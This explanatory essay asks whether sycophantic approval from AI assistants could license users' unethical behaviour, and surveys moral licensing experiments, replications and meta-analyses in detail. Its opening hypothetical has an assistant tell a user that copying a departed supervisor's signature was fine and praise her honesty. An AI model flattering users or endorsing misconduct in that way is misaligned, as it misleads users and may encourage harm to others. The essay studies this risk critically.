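# Could validation from AI assistants license users' unethical behavior?

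## What is moral licensing, and what would it mean for a chatbot to cause it?

Moral licensing is a proposed effect in social psychology in which people who have just done something good, or have just been told that they are good, then behave worse than they otherwise would have. Psychologists have tested the idea since 2001, mostly in short experiments on prejudice, charitable giving and cheating, and they still disagree about how large the effect is and when, if ever, it occurs. The dispute now has some practical importance because AI assistants often approve of what users say they have done, and this approval might license misconduct. Part of the approval is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts warrant.

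Suppose a user named Dana needs a countersignature on an old training record. The supervisor who ran the training has left the company, so Dana copies the supervisor's signature from an earlier form and pastes it in. Dana then tells an AI assistant about this and asks whether it was fine. The assistant says it was, since the training took place and the supervisor would have signed, and adds that Dana clearly cares about doing things properly. A week later, Dana is filling out a mileage claim that nobody will check and could easily add sixty miles.

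The conversation might do harm in two ways. The first is a direct endorsement effect, in which approval of an act makes the user more likely to do or defend that act. Dana might paste in another signature next month, or defend the practice to a colleague who objects. The second is a spillover, which is a change in conduct that the conversation was not about. Dana might pad the mileage claim, for example. Moral licensing in the strict sense is a harmful spillover. The direct endorsement effect is easy to explain, since an adviser Dana trusts said the practice was acceptable and Dana believed it. Spillover is more surprising because nothing in the reply bears on mileage. Proof that people repeat what an assistant approves would not show that they also start cheating elsewhere.

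The border between the two is blurred. Signing a colleague's name on a delivery note is closer to the original act than padding a claim is, but it is not the same act. Licensing researchers have had the same trouble drawing the line. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) had two people code the experiments in the field. The coders agreed only moderately on whether the good deed and the bad deed belonged to the same domain (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.92 or better on three other features.

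The assistant's reply also combined two kinds of approval. "Pasting the signature was fine" is act approval, which gives Dana a reason to repeat the act. "You care about doing things properly" is person praise. It doesn't permit any particular act, but Dana can still draw on it when making the mileage claim, so one might guess that it is the likelier source of spillover. That guess could be wrong, because hearing that a small forgery is fine could weaken Dana's respect for paperwork generally, and being called honest could make Dana more honest.

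### The two-step experiment

Nobody can observe what Dana would have claimed without the conversation, and a single case can't show licensing, so experimenters compare groups. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. One group performs, recalls or imagines a moral act, while a control group does not. Everyone then faces a choice with some moral content. If the groups choose differently, the researchers attribute the difference to the opening task.

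The licensing version of this design began with Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*. In their second experiment, 132 Princeton undergraduates made two hiring decisions. They first chose one of five applicants for a starting job at a consulting firm. The researchers made one applicant plainly the best, with a prestigious college, an economics degree and the highest grades. That applicant was a White man for the control group and either a White woman or a Black man for the other groups. The remaining four applicants were always White men, so students outside the control group who chose on merit also chose the only woman or the only Black candidate.

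After three filler questions, half the students imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to tour building sites and bargain with foremen, and rated whether the job was better suited to one gender. The other half imagined being police chief in a White rural town where officers told racist jokes and a Black patrolman had already quit, and rated whether a job on the force was better suited to one ethnicity. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored a man or a White candidate, students who had seen a female or Black star applicant averaged 4.8 and the control group averaged 4.4. Excluding the 22 students who had not picked the star applicant widened the gap to 4.9 against 4.3.

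Monin and Miller took this to mean that people need very little to feel licensed. Picking the best-qualified applicant is hardly evidence of an unprejudiced mind, yet the students behaved as though they had proved they had one. The later "misdeed" was also slight, and much less serious than falsifying a claim. The scenarios gave students a respectable reason to prefer a White man, and nobody lost a job over the answer.

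Their third experiment tested whether the audience mattered. Some students made both choices for the same experimenter. Others answered the police question for a second experimenter, who would not know about their earlier choice. Answers to the police question averaged 4.9 with one audience, 4.8 with two and 4.2 without credentials. This suggests that people were reassuring themselves and not only the experimenter, which would have to be true for a private chat to license anything. But the evidence is weak, because only 30 students took part across three conditions.

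A bigger gap between these experiments and Dana's case is that Dana did no good deed. Monin and Miller studied people whose own actions gave evidence of their goodness, and set aside cases in which the evidence came from someone else. Blanken and colleagues went further and excluded any study without a real, recalled or intended good deed, because they defined moral licensing as requiring one. The question about chatbots therefore needs a broader definition, in which moral licensing is behaving less morally after a good deed, or after an assurance of one's goodness, than one would have without it. Evidence about the effects of good deeds does not necessarily apply to assurances.

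### The opposite result, and two accounts of licensing

Plenty of older research suggests the opposite effect, moral consistency, in which a good deed or a moral self-description leads to better behavior afterwards. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more willing to give blood themselves. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, describe a 1975 study that is closer to the case of a flattering chatbot because it involved repeated person praise. Fifth graders who were repeatedly told that they were tidy littered less than those who were told that they ought to be tidy. But the study measured only behavior related to the praised trait, so it doesn't show whether the praise affected other conduct, such as cheating on schoolwork.

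Researchers have not settled when good behavior leads to more good behavior and when it licenses bad behavior. Mullen and Monin's review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015), concludes that people tend toward consistency when they think abstractly about how an act connects to their values, and toward licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. According to Effron, licensing seems most likely when people see their good behavior as evidence that they are not immoral, but don't see morality as central to who they are. If so, "you did nothing wrong" might be a riskier thing to tell Dana than "you are a deeply honest person", which is the reverse of the guess above. The support for this is thin, since Blanken and colleagues found practically the same average effect whether participants had focused on their good traits or their good actions.

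Psychologists have two accounts of how licensing would work, and both can explain the same misdeed. Suppose the sixty miles Dana claimed were a detour to see a friend on the way back from a client. In the moral credits account, good deeds earn credit that bad deeds use up. Dana knows that claiming the detour is dishonest but feels entitled to a small lapse. In the moral credentials account, good deeds prove good character, which changes how a person sees their next act. Dana reasons that an honest person would not pad a claim, so the detour must have been part of the work trip.

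Merritt and colleagues proposed two ways to tell credits from credentials. The first is to ask how wrong the act looks to Dana, who should judge it as harshly as anyone else would if credits are at work, but more mildly if credentials are. The second is to see whether the license runs out. Credits get used up, and Dana should feel somewhat worse after using them, whereas credentials keep working as long as each new act allows an innocent reading. Merritt and colleagues suspected that both processes are real, with credentials covering ambiguous acts in the same domain as the good deed and credits covering misdeeds in other domains. Their evidence for this division came from readers judging a fictional executive rather than themselves, and Blanken and colleagues could not test it because published experiments rarely record what participants were thinking.

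Researchers studying chatbots could detect credentials by surveying users on whether a later act was wrong. That question would miss credits, because a user acting on credits would still say the act was wrong.

### Effect sizes and the comparison group

Researchers report these differences as an effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average of the licensed group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

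d expresses the gap in units of the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals ordinarily vary. Hedges' g is the same quantity with a correction for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Monin and Miller's hiring result is roughly 0.44.

Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons, with 7,397 participants, and found an average d of 0.31. If padding on mileage claims had a standard deviation of 40 miles, that would mean about 12 extra miles per claim. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random person from the licensed group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect. Later analyses that correct for unpublished null results put the effect lower, possibly at zero, and Ferguson and colleagues note that one large multi-site replication of Monin and Miller found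 a d of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. A study needs 165 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.31, and Blanken and colleagues estimate that the average licensing study had a 28% chance.

To interpret the size of a licensing effect, we need to know what the licensed group was compared with. Many experiments compare people who recall a good deed with people who recall a bad one. Merritt and colleagues describe one in which people who recalled a moral act cheated more on a math task than those who recalled an immoral act. Guilt alone could have produced this difference by making the second group cheat less. Suppose 30% of people cheat after recalling a good deed, 30% after recalling a trip to the shops and 20% after recalling something shameful. A study without the shopping group would report a ten-point licensing effect, even though recalling a good deed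 changed nothing. Mullen and Monin found many studies like this, which they call "donut" designs because the neutral middle condition is missing. *Moral Licensing*, by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, which requires worse behavior than in a neutral condition.

In Blanken and colleagues' data, the average effect was about the same with neutral controls (0.31) as with negative ones (0.30), but an individual study still needs a neutral baseline. Researchers studying chatbots will be tempted to compare an assistant that approves with one that objects, and objections have effects of their own. Monin and Miller cite a 1973 experiment in which researchers used false readings of bodily arousal to persuade students who thought themselves unprejudiced that they were prejudiced. Those students then gave more money to a Black panhandler. Similarly, an assistant that scolded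 Dana about the signature might well make the next mileage claim unusually honest, and the approving assistant would look harmful by comparison. A neutral baseline would be an assistant that neither approves nor disapproves, perhaps one that only fixes the record's formatting.

### Three links

A chatbot is partly responsible for Dana's padded claim only if assistants approve too readily, their approval changes how users see themselves or the act, and that change alters what users do.

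Researchers can tell from transcripts whether a model approves too readily, provided they have some standard for what approval each case deserved. If the supervisor had emailed permission to use her signature, "that was fine" would be correct. But even a very high rate of unwarranted approval wouldn't show that users take it seriously. Dana may know that assistants flatter people and give the approval little weight.

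Showing that the user's view changed requires measuring users, and the change to look for differs between the direct endorsement effect and spillover. Dana might come to think better of pasted signatures with no change in moral self-image, meaning how moral a person currently thinks they are. That would be enough for Dana to repeat the act. Spillover requires a change that also affects other decisions, and the usual candidate is a raised moral self-image. Merritt and colleagues report one experiment in which people who imagined doing something altruistic rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful. These higher ratings statistically accounted for their later preference for a luxury over a necessity, although choosing a luxury such as designer jeans is at most a minor wrong.

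Showing that a chatbot's validation changes users' conduct requires a record of their behavior, ideally with money or someone else's interests at stake, because what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they do. The classic licensing experiments mainly address whether conduct changes, and they tested this with participants' own good deeds.

Effects also shrink when they work through an intermediate step. Suppose approval raises moral self-image by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of self-image raises cheating by 0.3 standard deviations. These figures are hypothetical but fairly generous. If approval affects cheating only through self-image, its effect is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. A study would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that.

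## Do the classic moral licensing experiments replicate?

Most of the classic moral licensing experiments have not replicated. Since 2014, several teams have repeated the best-known ones or run close variants, usually with far more participants than the originals had. In most cases, people who had just done or recalled something good behaved no worse than other participants. One classic effect replicated at a fraction of its original size, and a few reversed, with people behaving better after doing or recalling something good, a pattern called moral consistency. Most of these teams preregistered their work, committing to a sample size and an analysis before they collected data. This stops researchers from trying several analyses and keeping only one that comes out positive.

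### Writing about one's own good traits

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) ran the classic experiments that come closest to a chatbot praising its user. Participants copied out nine words and then used them in a short story about themselves. One group received words for good traits, another received words for bad traits, and a third received neutral words. In one experiment, participants could then pledge money to a charity. In another, they imagined managing a factory under an industry agreement to run pollution filters 60% of the time, and said how often they would run theirs.

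People who had written about their good traits were less generous (d = 0.62) and less cooperative (d = 0.59) than the neutral group. These effects are large for this field, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.11 to 1.35. Because that range includes zero, the original data were already compatible with no licensing.

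In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2014) obtained the original questionnaires and repeated the charity experiment with 105 students in a Dutch laboratory and the factory experiment with 150. They then gave both tasks to 940 Americans online. People who wrote about their good traits did not differ reliably from the neutral group in any of the three studies. Combining the three replications with the two original experiments gave an average d of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

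The one difference in the American sample was that people who had written about their bad traits offered more to charity than either of the other groups, a pattern researchers call moral cleansing. The gap between the good-trait and bad-trait groups was statistically significant, so a study with only those two groups would have looked like a successful replication of licensing.

However, between 44% and 56% of participants in each study didn't follow the instructions. Some wrote about another person, and others used the words to deny having the traits. Blanken and colleagues still found no licensing when they looked only at people who wrote about their own good traits. That check is weaker than the main comparison, because people who willingly describe themselves as caring may differ from people who won't. Some users will dismiss a compliment from an assistant, so the same problem would arise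 with a chatbot.

Rotella and Barclay (2020), in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*, looked for a personality difference that might explain why some people license themselves. They measured cooperative preferences, or how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs, but found neither licensing nor cleansing. Donnelly and colleagues later re-ran two charitable-giving studies from this paper, and both showed consistency.

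### Proving oneself unprejudiced

Monin and Miller's first experiment has replicated best. They surveyed 202 students and had some of them mark five sexist statements as right or wrong. One group saw statements about "most women" (for example, that most women are better off at home with the children), and another saw statements about "some women". Monin and Miller reasoned that students who saw the "most" version would reject more of the statements and so feel surer that they had shown they weren't sexist. Everyone then answered the cement-company question.

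*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated this with 3,134 people, most of them students at 20 North American institutions and the rest online. On the seven-point scale, where higher numbers favored a man, the "most" group averaged 4.44 and the "some" group 4.31 (d of about 0.15). With so many participants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, although only 14% of the separate samples showed a significant effect.

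The usual comparison with an original d of 0.87 overstates the drop, because that figure covers only the men. The original effect for women was 0.10. Weighting the two figures by the number of men and women gives roughly 0.54, so the effect shrank to a little under a third of its original size. Ebersole and colleagues had set out to test the difference between men and women, found none, and added the overall comparison after seeing the results. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, but *Be careful what you wish for* (Monin, 2016) pointed out that the original theory had predicted only the overall effect.

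A more serious problem is that the replication left out the group that saw no statements. In Monin and Miller's original experiment, that group averaged 4.5, between the "most" group at 4.8 and the "some" group at 4.3. Some people in the "some" group had presumably just agreed with a mildly sexist statement, and they may have answered the job question more carefully as a result. The original data don't show whether this happened, because the "some" and no-statement groups didn't differ significantly among the men. The best-replicated result in the field therefore doesn't strictly show that people behaved worse than they would have without seeing any statements.

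Monin and Miller's second experiment, in which students first chose a star job applicant, has replicated less well. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated it online with 932 Americans as a registered report, which reviewers accept before anyone collects the data. Chambers (2023) approved the plan in *Revisiting moral licensing*.

The original effect was 0.44 across both scenarios. In the replication, people who had seen a star applicant who was Black were about as likely as the control group to favor a White police officer (d = 0.08). People who had seen a star applicant who was female favored men for the cement job less than the control group did (d = −0.38), which is a consistency effect, the opposite of a licensing effect. Excluding participants who hadn't picked the star applicant made this reversal larger.

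Xiao and colleagues also added two groups to test for effects across domains. Some participants saw a Black star applicant and then answered the question about men and women, while others saw a female star and then answered the question about race. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. This is a little evidence against spillover between domains, though the researchers hadn't planned their sample around this test and both domains involve prejudice.

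Effron and two coauthors reported in 2009 that people who had the opportunity to endorse Barack Obama were then more willing to favor Whites over Blacks. Their first experiment had 84 participants, which gave it a 41% chance of detecting a typical licensing effect. In *Moral Credentials and the 2020 Democratic Presidential Primary*, Giurge, Lin and Effron (2021) tested their prediction that endorsing a woman for president would similarly increase bias toward men.

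In March 2020 they recruited 2,143 Democrats online. One group chose between Donald Trump and a female Democrat (Elizabeth Warren or Amy Klobuchar), a second chose between Trump and a male Democrat, and a third made no choice. All three groups then answered the cement-company question. Nearly everyone offered a woman endorsed her, but this group favored men for the job slightly less than people who had made no choice (d = −0.12), and about as much as people who had endorsed a male Democrat (d = 0.02).

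Choosing anyone over Trump may be too easy to feel like a credential, so Giurge and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,228 Democrats, in which the male opponent was an anti-Trump Republican or an independent. They again found no licensing. These experiments test whether the Obama result extends to gender, so they don't directly contradict it. Almost all the participants in the first experiment had also supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, so the control group may already have felt they weren't sexist.

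### Cheating after a good deed

The studies described so far measured opinions, pledges and imagined decisions, whereas padding a mileage claim, as Dana might, takes someone else's money. Mazar and Zhong (2010) came much closer to that, reporting that people who bought environmentally friendly products then cheated more and were less generous. If the effect is real, it would be a clear case of spillover.

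Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová (2019), in *Green consumption does not make people cheat*, tested whether green consumption leads to cheating in one close replication and two looser ones, with 1,274 people in all. They used three established tasks in which participants could earn money by cheating. Participants assigned to green consumption cheated no more than the others. The same researchers then ran a preregistered web experiment with 1,765 people, reported in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021), in which recalling past green behavior didn't lead people to act less green.

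For the question about chatbots, the cheating result probably deserves more weight than any other single replication, because it measured conduct that cost somebody money and was unrelated to the good deed. But the good deed was a purchase people made themselves, and an assistant telling Dana that forging a signature was fine might affect honesty in a way that shopping doesn't.

### A random sample of the literature

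Donnelly and colleagues picked studies to replicate at random, which addresses the possible objection that replicators have chosen the weakest experiments or the ones most likely to become dated. They began with 224 articles that either appeared in one of two major reviews of the field or cited the 2015 meta-analysis. They kept experiments that tried to induce licensing and could be run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. Students in a doctoral seminar on open science then replicated 22 of them.

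Each student preregistered the replication, asked the original researchers for any materials that weren't public, and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original study. A second student checked the survey and the analysis. The team left one study out of the totals because its materials had changed meaning over the years. Some of the remaining studies tested whether licensing appeared under one condition but not another. The team counted the result for each condition separately, which brought the total to 25 findings.

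| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% consists of two findings, one of them only marginally significant. Even if licensing never happened, 25 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of about 0.6 significant licensing results by chance, and one or two is not much more than that. The five consistency findings, three on charitable giving and two on environmental behavior, are harder to attribute to chance.

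The original studies had little chance of measuring these effects well. Donnelly and colleagues calculated each study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The typical original had 59% power to detect the effect it reported, but only 11% power to detect the effect found in its replication. Only a quarter of the originals reached the conventional standard of 80%. Four out of five replications found a smaller effect than the original, and 64% found an effect in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

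The null results don't rule out a small effect, though, because 2.5 times a small sample may still be too small to detect one. If an original study had 50 people in each group, a replication with 125 in each would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.15 in *Many Labs 3*. A real but weak licensing effect could therefore produce a long run of null results. But it would be unlikely to produce more significant results for consistency than for licensing, and the audit found five for consistency and two for licensing. It seems more likely that some situations produce consistency, a few may produce licensing, and most produce no detectable effect.

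The two licensing findings that replicated, one clearly and one marginally, both involve dishonesty. The clear replication was of a finding by Berger and colleagues (2020) that people who earned income through a platform with a social purpose reported less of it as taxable. The marginal one was of a finding by Greene and Low (2014) that people who recalled helping others were more dishonest afterwards. These behaviors are closer to Dana's mileage claim than hiring opinions are, so the findings deserve some weight. But people in the tax experiment apparently misreported the same income that had made them feel virtuous, which is narrower than becoming less honest in general. And the largest set of cheating experiments, by Urban and colleagues, found no licensing effect.

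The audit seems to exist only as a set of slides from 2024, which makes the individual replications hard to check. Donnelly and colleagues also meant to include only studies with a neutral baseline, but the comparisons they list include writing about helping people versus writing about hurting them. Including such comparisons would tend to make licensing look more common, so it doesn't explain why they found so little of it.

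### Could the replications be at fault?

Defenders of licensing have raised three main objections to the failed replications, and each can account for some of the failures.

Xiao, Giurge, and Rotella and Barclay ran their experiments online, and the entire audit was online too. Licensing may be weaker online because participants feel less observed than they would in a laboratory, and *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) presents evidence that this explains many of the failed online replications. Xiao and colleagues agree that large in-person studies should come next. But the two Dutch replications of Sachdeva's work also failed, even though they took place in a laboratory where an experimenter showed participants to their desks. The online setting also doesn't easily explain why Xiao's participants showed no effect for race and a clear reversal for gender. If a lack of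 observation does explain the online failures, harm from chatbots is less likely, because someone typing to an assistant alone is about as unobserved as someone taking an online survey.

Another objection is that the materials are out of date. Choosing a woman because she was the best candidate may have felt like proof of fairness in 2001, but people today may connect it with disputes over affirmative action. One of Xiao's reviewers suggested that this association led participants to insist afterwards that gender shouldn't matter. That would explain the reversal and is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it.

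Xiao's data contradict a simpler version of the same objection, that Americans have become less prejudiced and so have less prejudice to license. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the control group averaged 5.06 in favor of men and 4.59 in favor of Whites, compared with about 4.5 and 4.2 in the original study. Changing attitudes might have affected the Giurge experiments, since voting for a woman in 2020 may not have felt like voting for Obama did in 2008. But they can't plausibly explain the failure to replicate Sachdeva's experiments, which were only five years old at the time and asked people to write about ordinary traits.

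The objection about weak or altered manipulations is the hardest to dismiss. Blanken's first two studies used a Dutch translation, and a pilot test suggested that Dutch readers found the good traits slightly less positive than Americans did. The American study used the English words but asked participants to donate from a bonus they might win rather than from their own money. Many participants also ignored the writing task. As Blanken and colleagues point out, these failures are therefore better evidence against this particular method than against licensing in general.

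The star-applicant task has a similar problem. Ethan Meyers, who reviewed Xiao's plan, doubted that the original experiment had tested moral credentials at all. Xiao and colleagues responded by adding questions at the end of the survey. Participants rated someone who hired the Black star applicant as less likely to be racist than someone who hired one of the others, and they rated a preference for White or male candidates as prejudiced. So they understood what the choices implied when asked, but they may not have thought about it while choosing.

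This defense also casts doubt on the original study. If choosing the star applicant never made anyone feel morally secure, then Monin and Miller's result was probably a false positive, and the case for licensing loses one of its founding experiments. The task may instead have worked in 2001 and stopped working since, but that would need its own evidence. Donnelly and colleagues recommend that researchers establish one reliable demonstration of licensing before extending the idea further. An assistant that explicitly tells users they acted well would at least be a stronger manipulation than a list of job applicants, but none of these replications tested anything like it.

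## What do the meta-analyses show after correction for publication bias?

After correction for publication bias, the average moral licensing effect is small and may well be zero. A larger effect might remain in one small group of experiments, in which participants knew that someone could see what they did. These conclusions come from five meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments and give larger experiments more weight.

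Blanken and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of moral licensing in 2015. *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) added more experiments and compared regions of the world. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) fixed errors in the earlier data and then tried to correct for selective publication. In 2024, Ferguson and colleagues widened the search to experiments that weren't designed to find licensing. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Amanda Rotella and three coauthors, 2025) compared experiments by how closely anyone watched the participants.

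In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean consistency.

| Meta-analysis | Effects | Average before correction | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | 91 | 0.31 | First overall estimate |
| Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch | 106 | 0.32 | Differences between regions |
| Kuper and Bott | 76 | 0.27 | Corrected estimates of −0.05 and 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | 217 | 0.11, leaving out studies of small requests | A split between good and bad outcomes |
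| Rotella and colleagues | 155 | 0.21 | A split between observed and unobserved participants |

### How selective publication inflates an average

Suppose good deeds have no effect on later behavior, and 400 research teams each test for licensing with 30 people per group. The two groups in each experiment will still differ a little by chance. The typical size of these chance differences, called the standard error of d, is √(2/30), or about 0.26. A result is statistically significant only if d is at least about twice that, or 0.52. Around 2.5% of the teams, or ten, will find a difference that large in the direction of licensing.

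If only those ten teams publish, every published effect will be above 0.52 and the average will be about 0.60. A meta-analyst who pooled them would report a medium-sized effect with a narrow confidence interval, even though there is no real effect.

Real selection is less complete than this. But if half the experiments in a meta-analysis had passed through such a filter and the other half were an unfiltered sample averaging zero, the overall average would be about 0.30, almost exactly what the first two meta-analyses found. An average of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of licensing until someone has checked for selection, though the match doesn't prove that selection produced the effect.

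Selection also makes published effects larger in small experiments than in large ones. With 300 people per group, an effect of only 0.16 is significant, and the published average under the same filter would be about 0.19. Most correction methods rely on this link between sample size and effect size, or on a surplus of results that only just reach significance.

Researchers can inflate results without hiding any experiments. Kuper and Bott mention stopping data collection at a convenient moment, dropping conditions, changing the outcome measure and selectively excluding outliers. Each practice makes false positives more common, so fewer experiments have to stay unpublished to produce the same misleading average.

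### The first two estimates

Blanken and colleagues included 34 unpublished comparisons, 20 of them from their own experiments, with an average effect size of 0.11. The 57 published comparisons averaged 0.43, and the smaller experiments among them tended to have larger effects. The well-known average of 0.31 combines both groups, and it would probably have been lower if Blanken and colleagues had found more unpublished work.

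The choice of experiments also favored licensing. When researchers had predicted licensing in one condition but not in another, Blanken and colleagues usually included only the first. For example, they included people who recalled a recent good deed but left out people who recalled a distant one. This is reasonable if researchers know when licensing should occur. Ferguson and colleagues object that there is no accepted theory of when it should, so the rule amounted to trusting each team's prediction. Both early meta-analyses also left out most research on consistency, because its authors didn't describe it as licensing research.

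Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch found average effects of 0.51 in North America, 0.24 in Western Europe and −0.37 in South-East Asia. The last figure deserves almost no weight because it comes from five measurements of the same 111 people in Thailand. Published effects were again much larger on average than unpublished ones (0.49 against 0.09), but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for region and type of control group.

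To show that publication bias couldn't explain their result, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch calculated a "fail-safe N", the number of unpublished null results needed to make the overall effect nonsignificant. Theirs was 4,531, but Kuper and Bott point out that the calculation is flawed. Suppose again that the true effect is zero, that 4,000 teams run experiments, and that only the 100 with significant licensing results publish. The usual formula would give a fail-safe N of about 20,000, even though adding the 3,900 unpublished experiments would bring the average down to zero. The formula wrongly assumes that the unpublished experiments average zero. With the 100 significant licensing results removed, the rest average slightly less than zero, and there are enough of them to offset the published results.

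Kuper and Bott also compared the two datasets line by line. Most entries matched, but Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's dataset contained one large error. Mazar and Zhong, whose experiment found that green shoppers cheated more, had reported standard errors as standard deviations, and Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch used the figures as printed. Because a standard error is much smaller than a standard deviation, they entered an effect of about 0.5 twice, as 3.19 and 3.55.

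Those two entries also distorted the comparison between control groups. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had found an average effect of 0.64 when the control group had done or recalled something bad, and 0.23 when the control group was neutral. More than half of this difference disappeared when Kuper and Bott corrected the data. Blanken and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who recalled good deeds gave more to charity, but they mistakenly entered it as a licensing effect of 0.41 instead of −0.41.

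### Two corrections that disagree

After fixing the errors and merging overlapping results, Kuper and Bott had 76 independent effects with an average of 0.27. They corrected this average for publication bias in two ways and got quite different estimates.

The first method, PET-PEESE, uses the link between an experiment's size and its result. The researcher plots each effect against its standard error and fits a line through the points. Larger experiments have smaller standard errors, so the height of the line at a standard error of zero is an estimate of what an infinitely large experiment would find. Such an experiment would need no luck to detect a real effect. Kuper and Bott's line was:

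predicted d = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

The fitted line predicts an effect of 0.30 for an experiment with 30 people per group and 0.06 for one with 300 per group. The corrected estimate is the line's intercept, −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. If the estimate had differed clearly from zero, the next step would have been a second fit using the square of the standard error, which is more accurate when there is a real effect.

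PET-PEESE can fail because it attributes the whole link between sample size and effect size to bias. Small experiments sometimes find larger effects for other reasons. For instance, laboratory experiments tend to be smaller than online ones, and licensing might be stronger in a laboratory. Kuper and Bott checked whether region or type of control group explained the link, and neither did. They also noted that several large replications used the same or nearly the same methods as small experiments but found much smaller effects, which is hard to explain without bias. But their models didn't separate laboratory experiments from online ones.

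In simulations, PET-PEESE can overestimate an effect when the true effect is zero and experiments vary a lot, and can underestimate a real effect when researchers have used questionable practices to make it look larger. It has worked at least once, on ego depletion, the idea that using willpower leaves people with less of it. A meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.62, but PET-PEESE put it at about zero, and two large replication projects then found no effect.

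Kuper and Bott's other method, a selection model, uses the significance threshold instead. If journals and researchers prefer significant results, the number of published results will drop abruptly above p = 0.05. The model estimates how much less likely nonsignificant results are to be published, then gives the published ones extra weight. For example, if a nonsignificant result is a fifth as likely to be published as a significant one, each published nonsignificant result counts five times. This method gave a corrected effect of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

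The corrected estimate depends on the significance threshold assumed for publication bias. Kuper and Bott first assumed that selection happened at the conventional 5% level, but some licensing researchers treat "marginally significant" results as support, and others use one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. When Kuper and Bott adjusted the threshold to allow for this, the estimate dropped to about 0.05 or lower and the model fit the data better. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive.

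The model also works less well when experiments measure several outcomes. A researcher may publish because one outcome was significant, while the meta-analyst, who can't tell which one it was, averages them all. Kuper and Bott simulated this situation and found that the model corrected too little.

For Europe, the two methods gave similar estimates of 0.10 and 0.11. For North America, they gave −0.13 and 0.31, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap, so at least one method must be badly wrong there. Across all the data, effects from 0.06 to 0.16 are compatible with both methods. Kuper and Bott concluded that the average effect is very small and that even 0.18 may be too high. This seems right, although their data can't rule out an effect of that size. If 0.18 were correct, an experiment would need about 485 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly three times what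 Blanken and colleagues had recommended.

### Doing harm and withholding help

An average effect near zero could result from licensing in some situations and consistency in others. Ferguson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 217 effects from 31,242 participants. They included any experiment in which people did, recalled or imagined something good, or wrote about their good traits, and then faced another moral choice. They accepted only control groups that hadn't done or recalled anything bad, which removes the "donut" problem.

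Licensing was reliable only when researchers measured bad behavior, such as cheating. Those 67 effects averaged 0.25, while effects on good behavior, such as donating, averaged −0.07. The printed confidence interval for the first average, 0.16 to 0.44, is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint. A second way of weighting the same data gave 0.24, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.33.

Part of this contrast comes from separate research on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone asks for a small favor and then a larger one. Ferguson and colleagues included 37 effects from experiments where both requests were prosocial, such as helping or giving to charity. Agreeing to the small request made people more likely to agree to the large one. The average effect was −0.44, larger in magnitude than the overall licensing effect in any of the five meta-analyses.

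The foot-in-the-door experiments all measured good behavior, so they lower the average for that category. Without them, the average is about 0.05 by a rough calculation, which is still well below 0.25. The difference between doing harm and withholding help therefore doesn't come entirely from these experiments.

Ferguson and colleagues' result matters for chatbots because the worry is mostly that their validation could license bad acts. Dana's padded mileage claim is an act against an employer, more like cheating on a test than giving less to charity. The average of 0.25 is the most favorable evidence in the five meta-analyses for the licensing of such acts.

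But the figure isn't corrected for publication bias, and half of the experiments behind it had 80 participants or fewer, the range where selective publication distorts results most. The two kinds of outcome can also be hard to tell apart. Ferguson and colleagues' coders agreed almost perfectly on the distinction, but Blanken and colleagues had dropped it because their coders found it unworkable. The coders couldn't say whether preferring a White job applicant to a Black one was more bad behavior or less good behavior.

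Ferguson and colleagues also compared experiments in which the good deed and the later choice were in different domains with those in which both were in the same domain. The different-domain effects averaged 0.17, in the direction of licensing, and the same-domain effects averaged −0.06. This gap roughly fits the worry that good behavior in one area might excuse lapses in another, but foot-in-the-door experiments probably explain some of it, because they often ask for the same kind of help twice. Blanken and colleagues, who left such studies out, found almost no difference (0.32 against 0.29), and Rotella and colleagues found no significant difference either.

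The effect also depended on the opening task. Imagined or hypothetical good deeds led to licensing (0.17), recalled ones had no effect on average, and deeds people actually performed led to consistency (−0.16).

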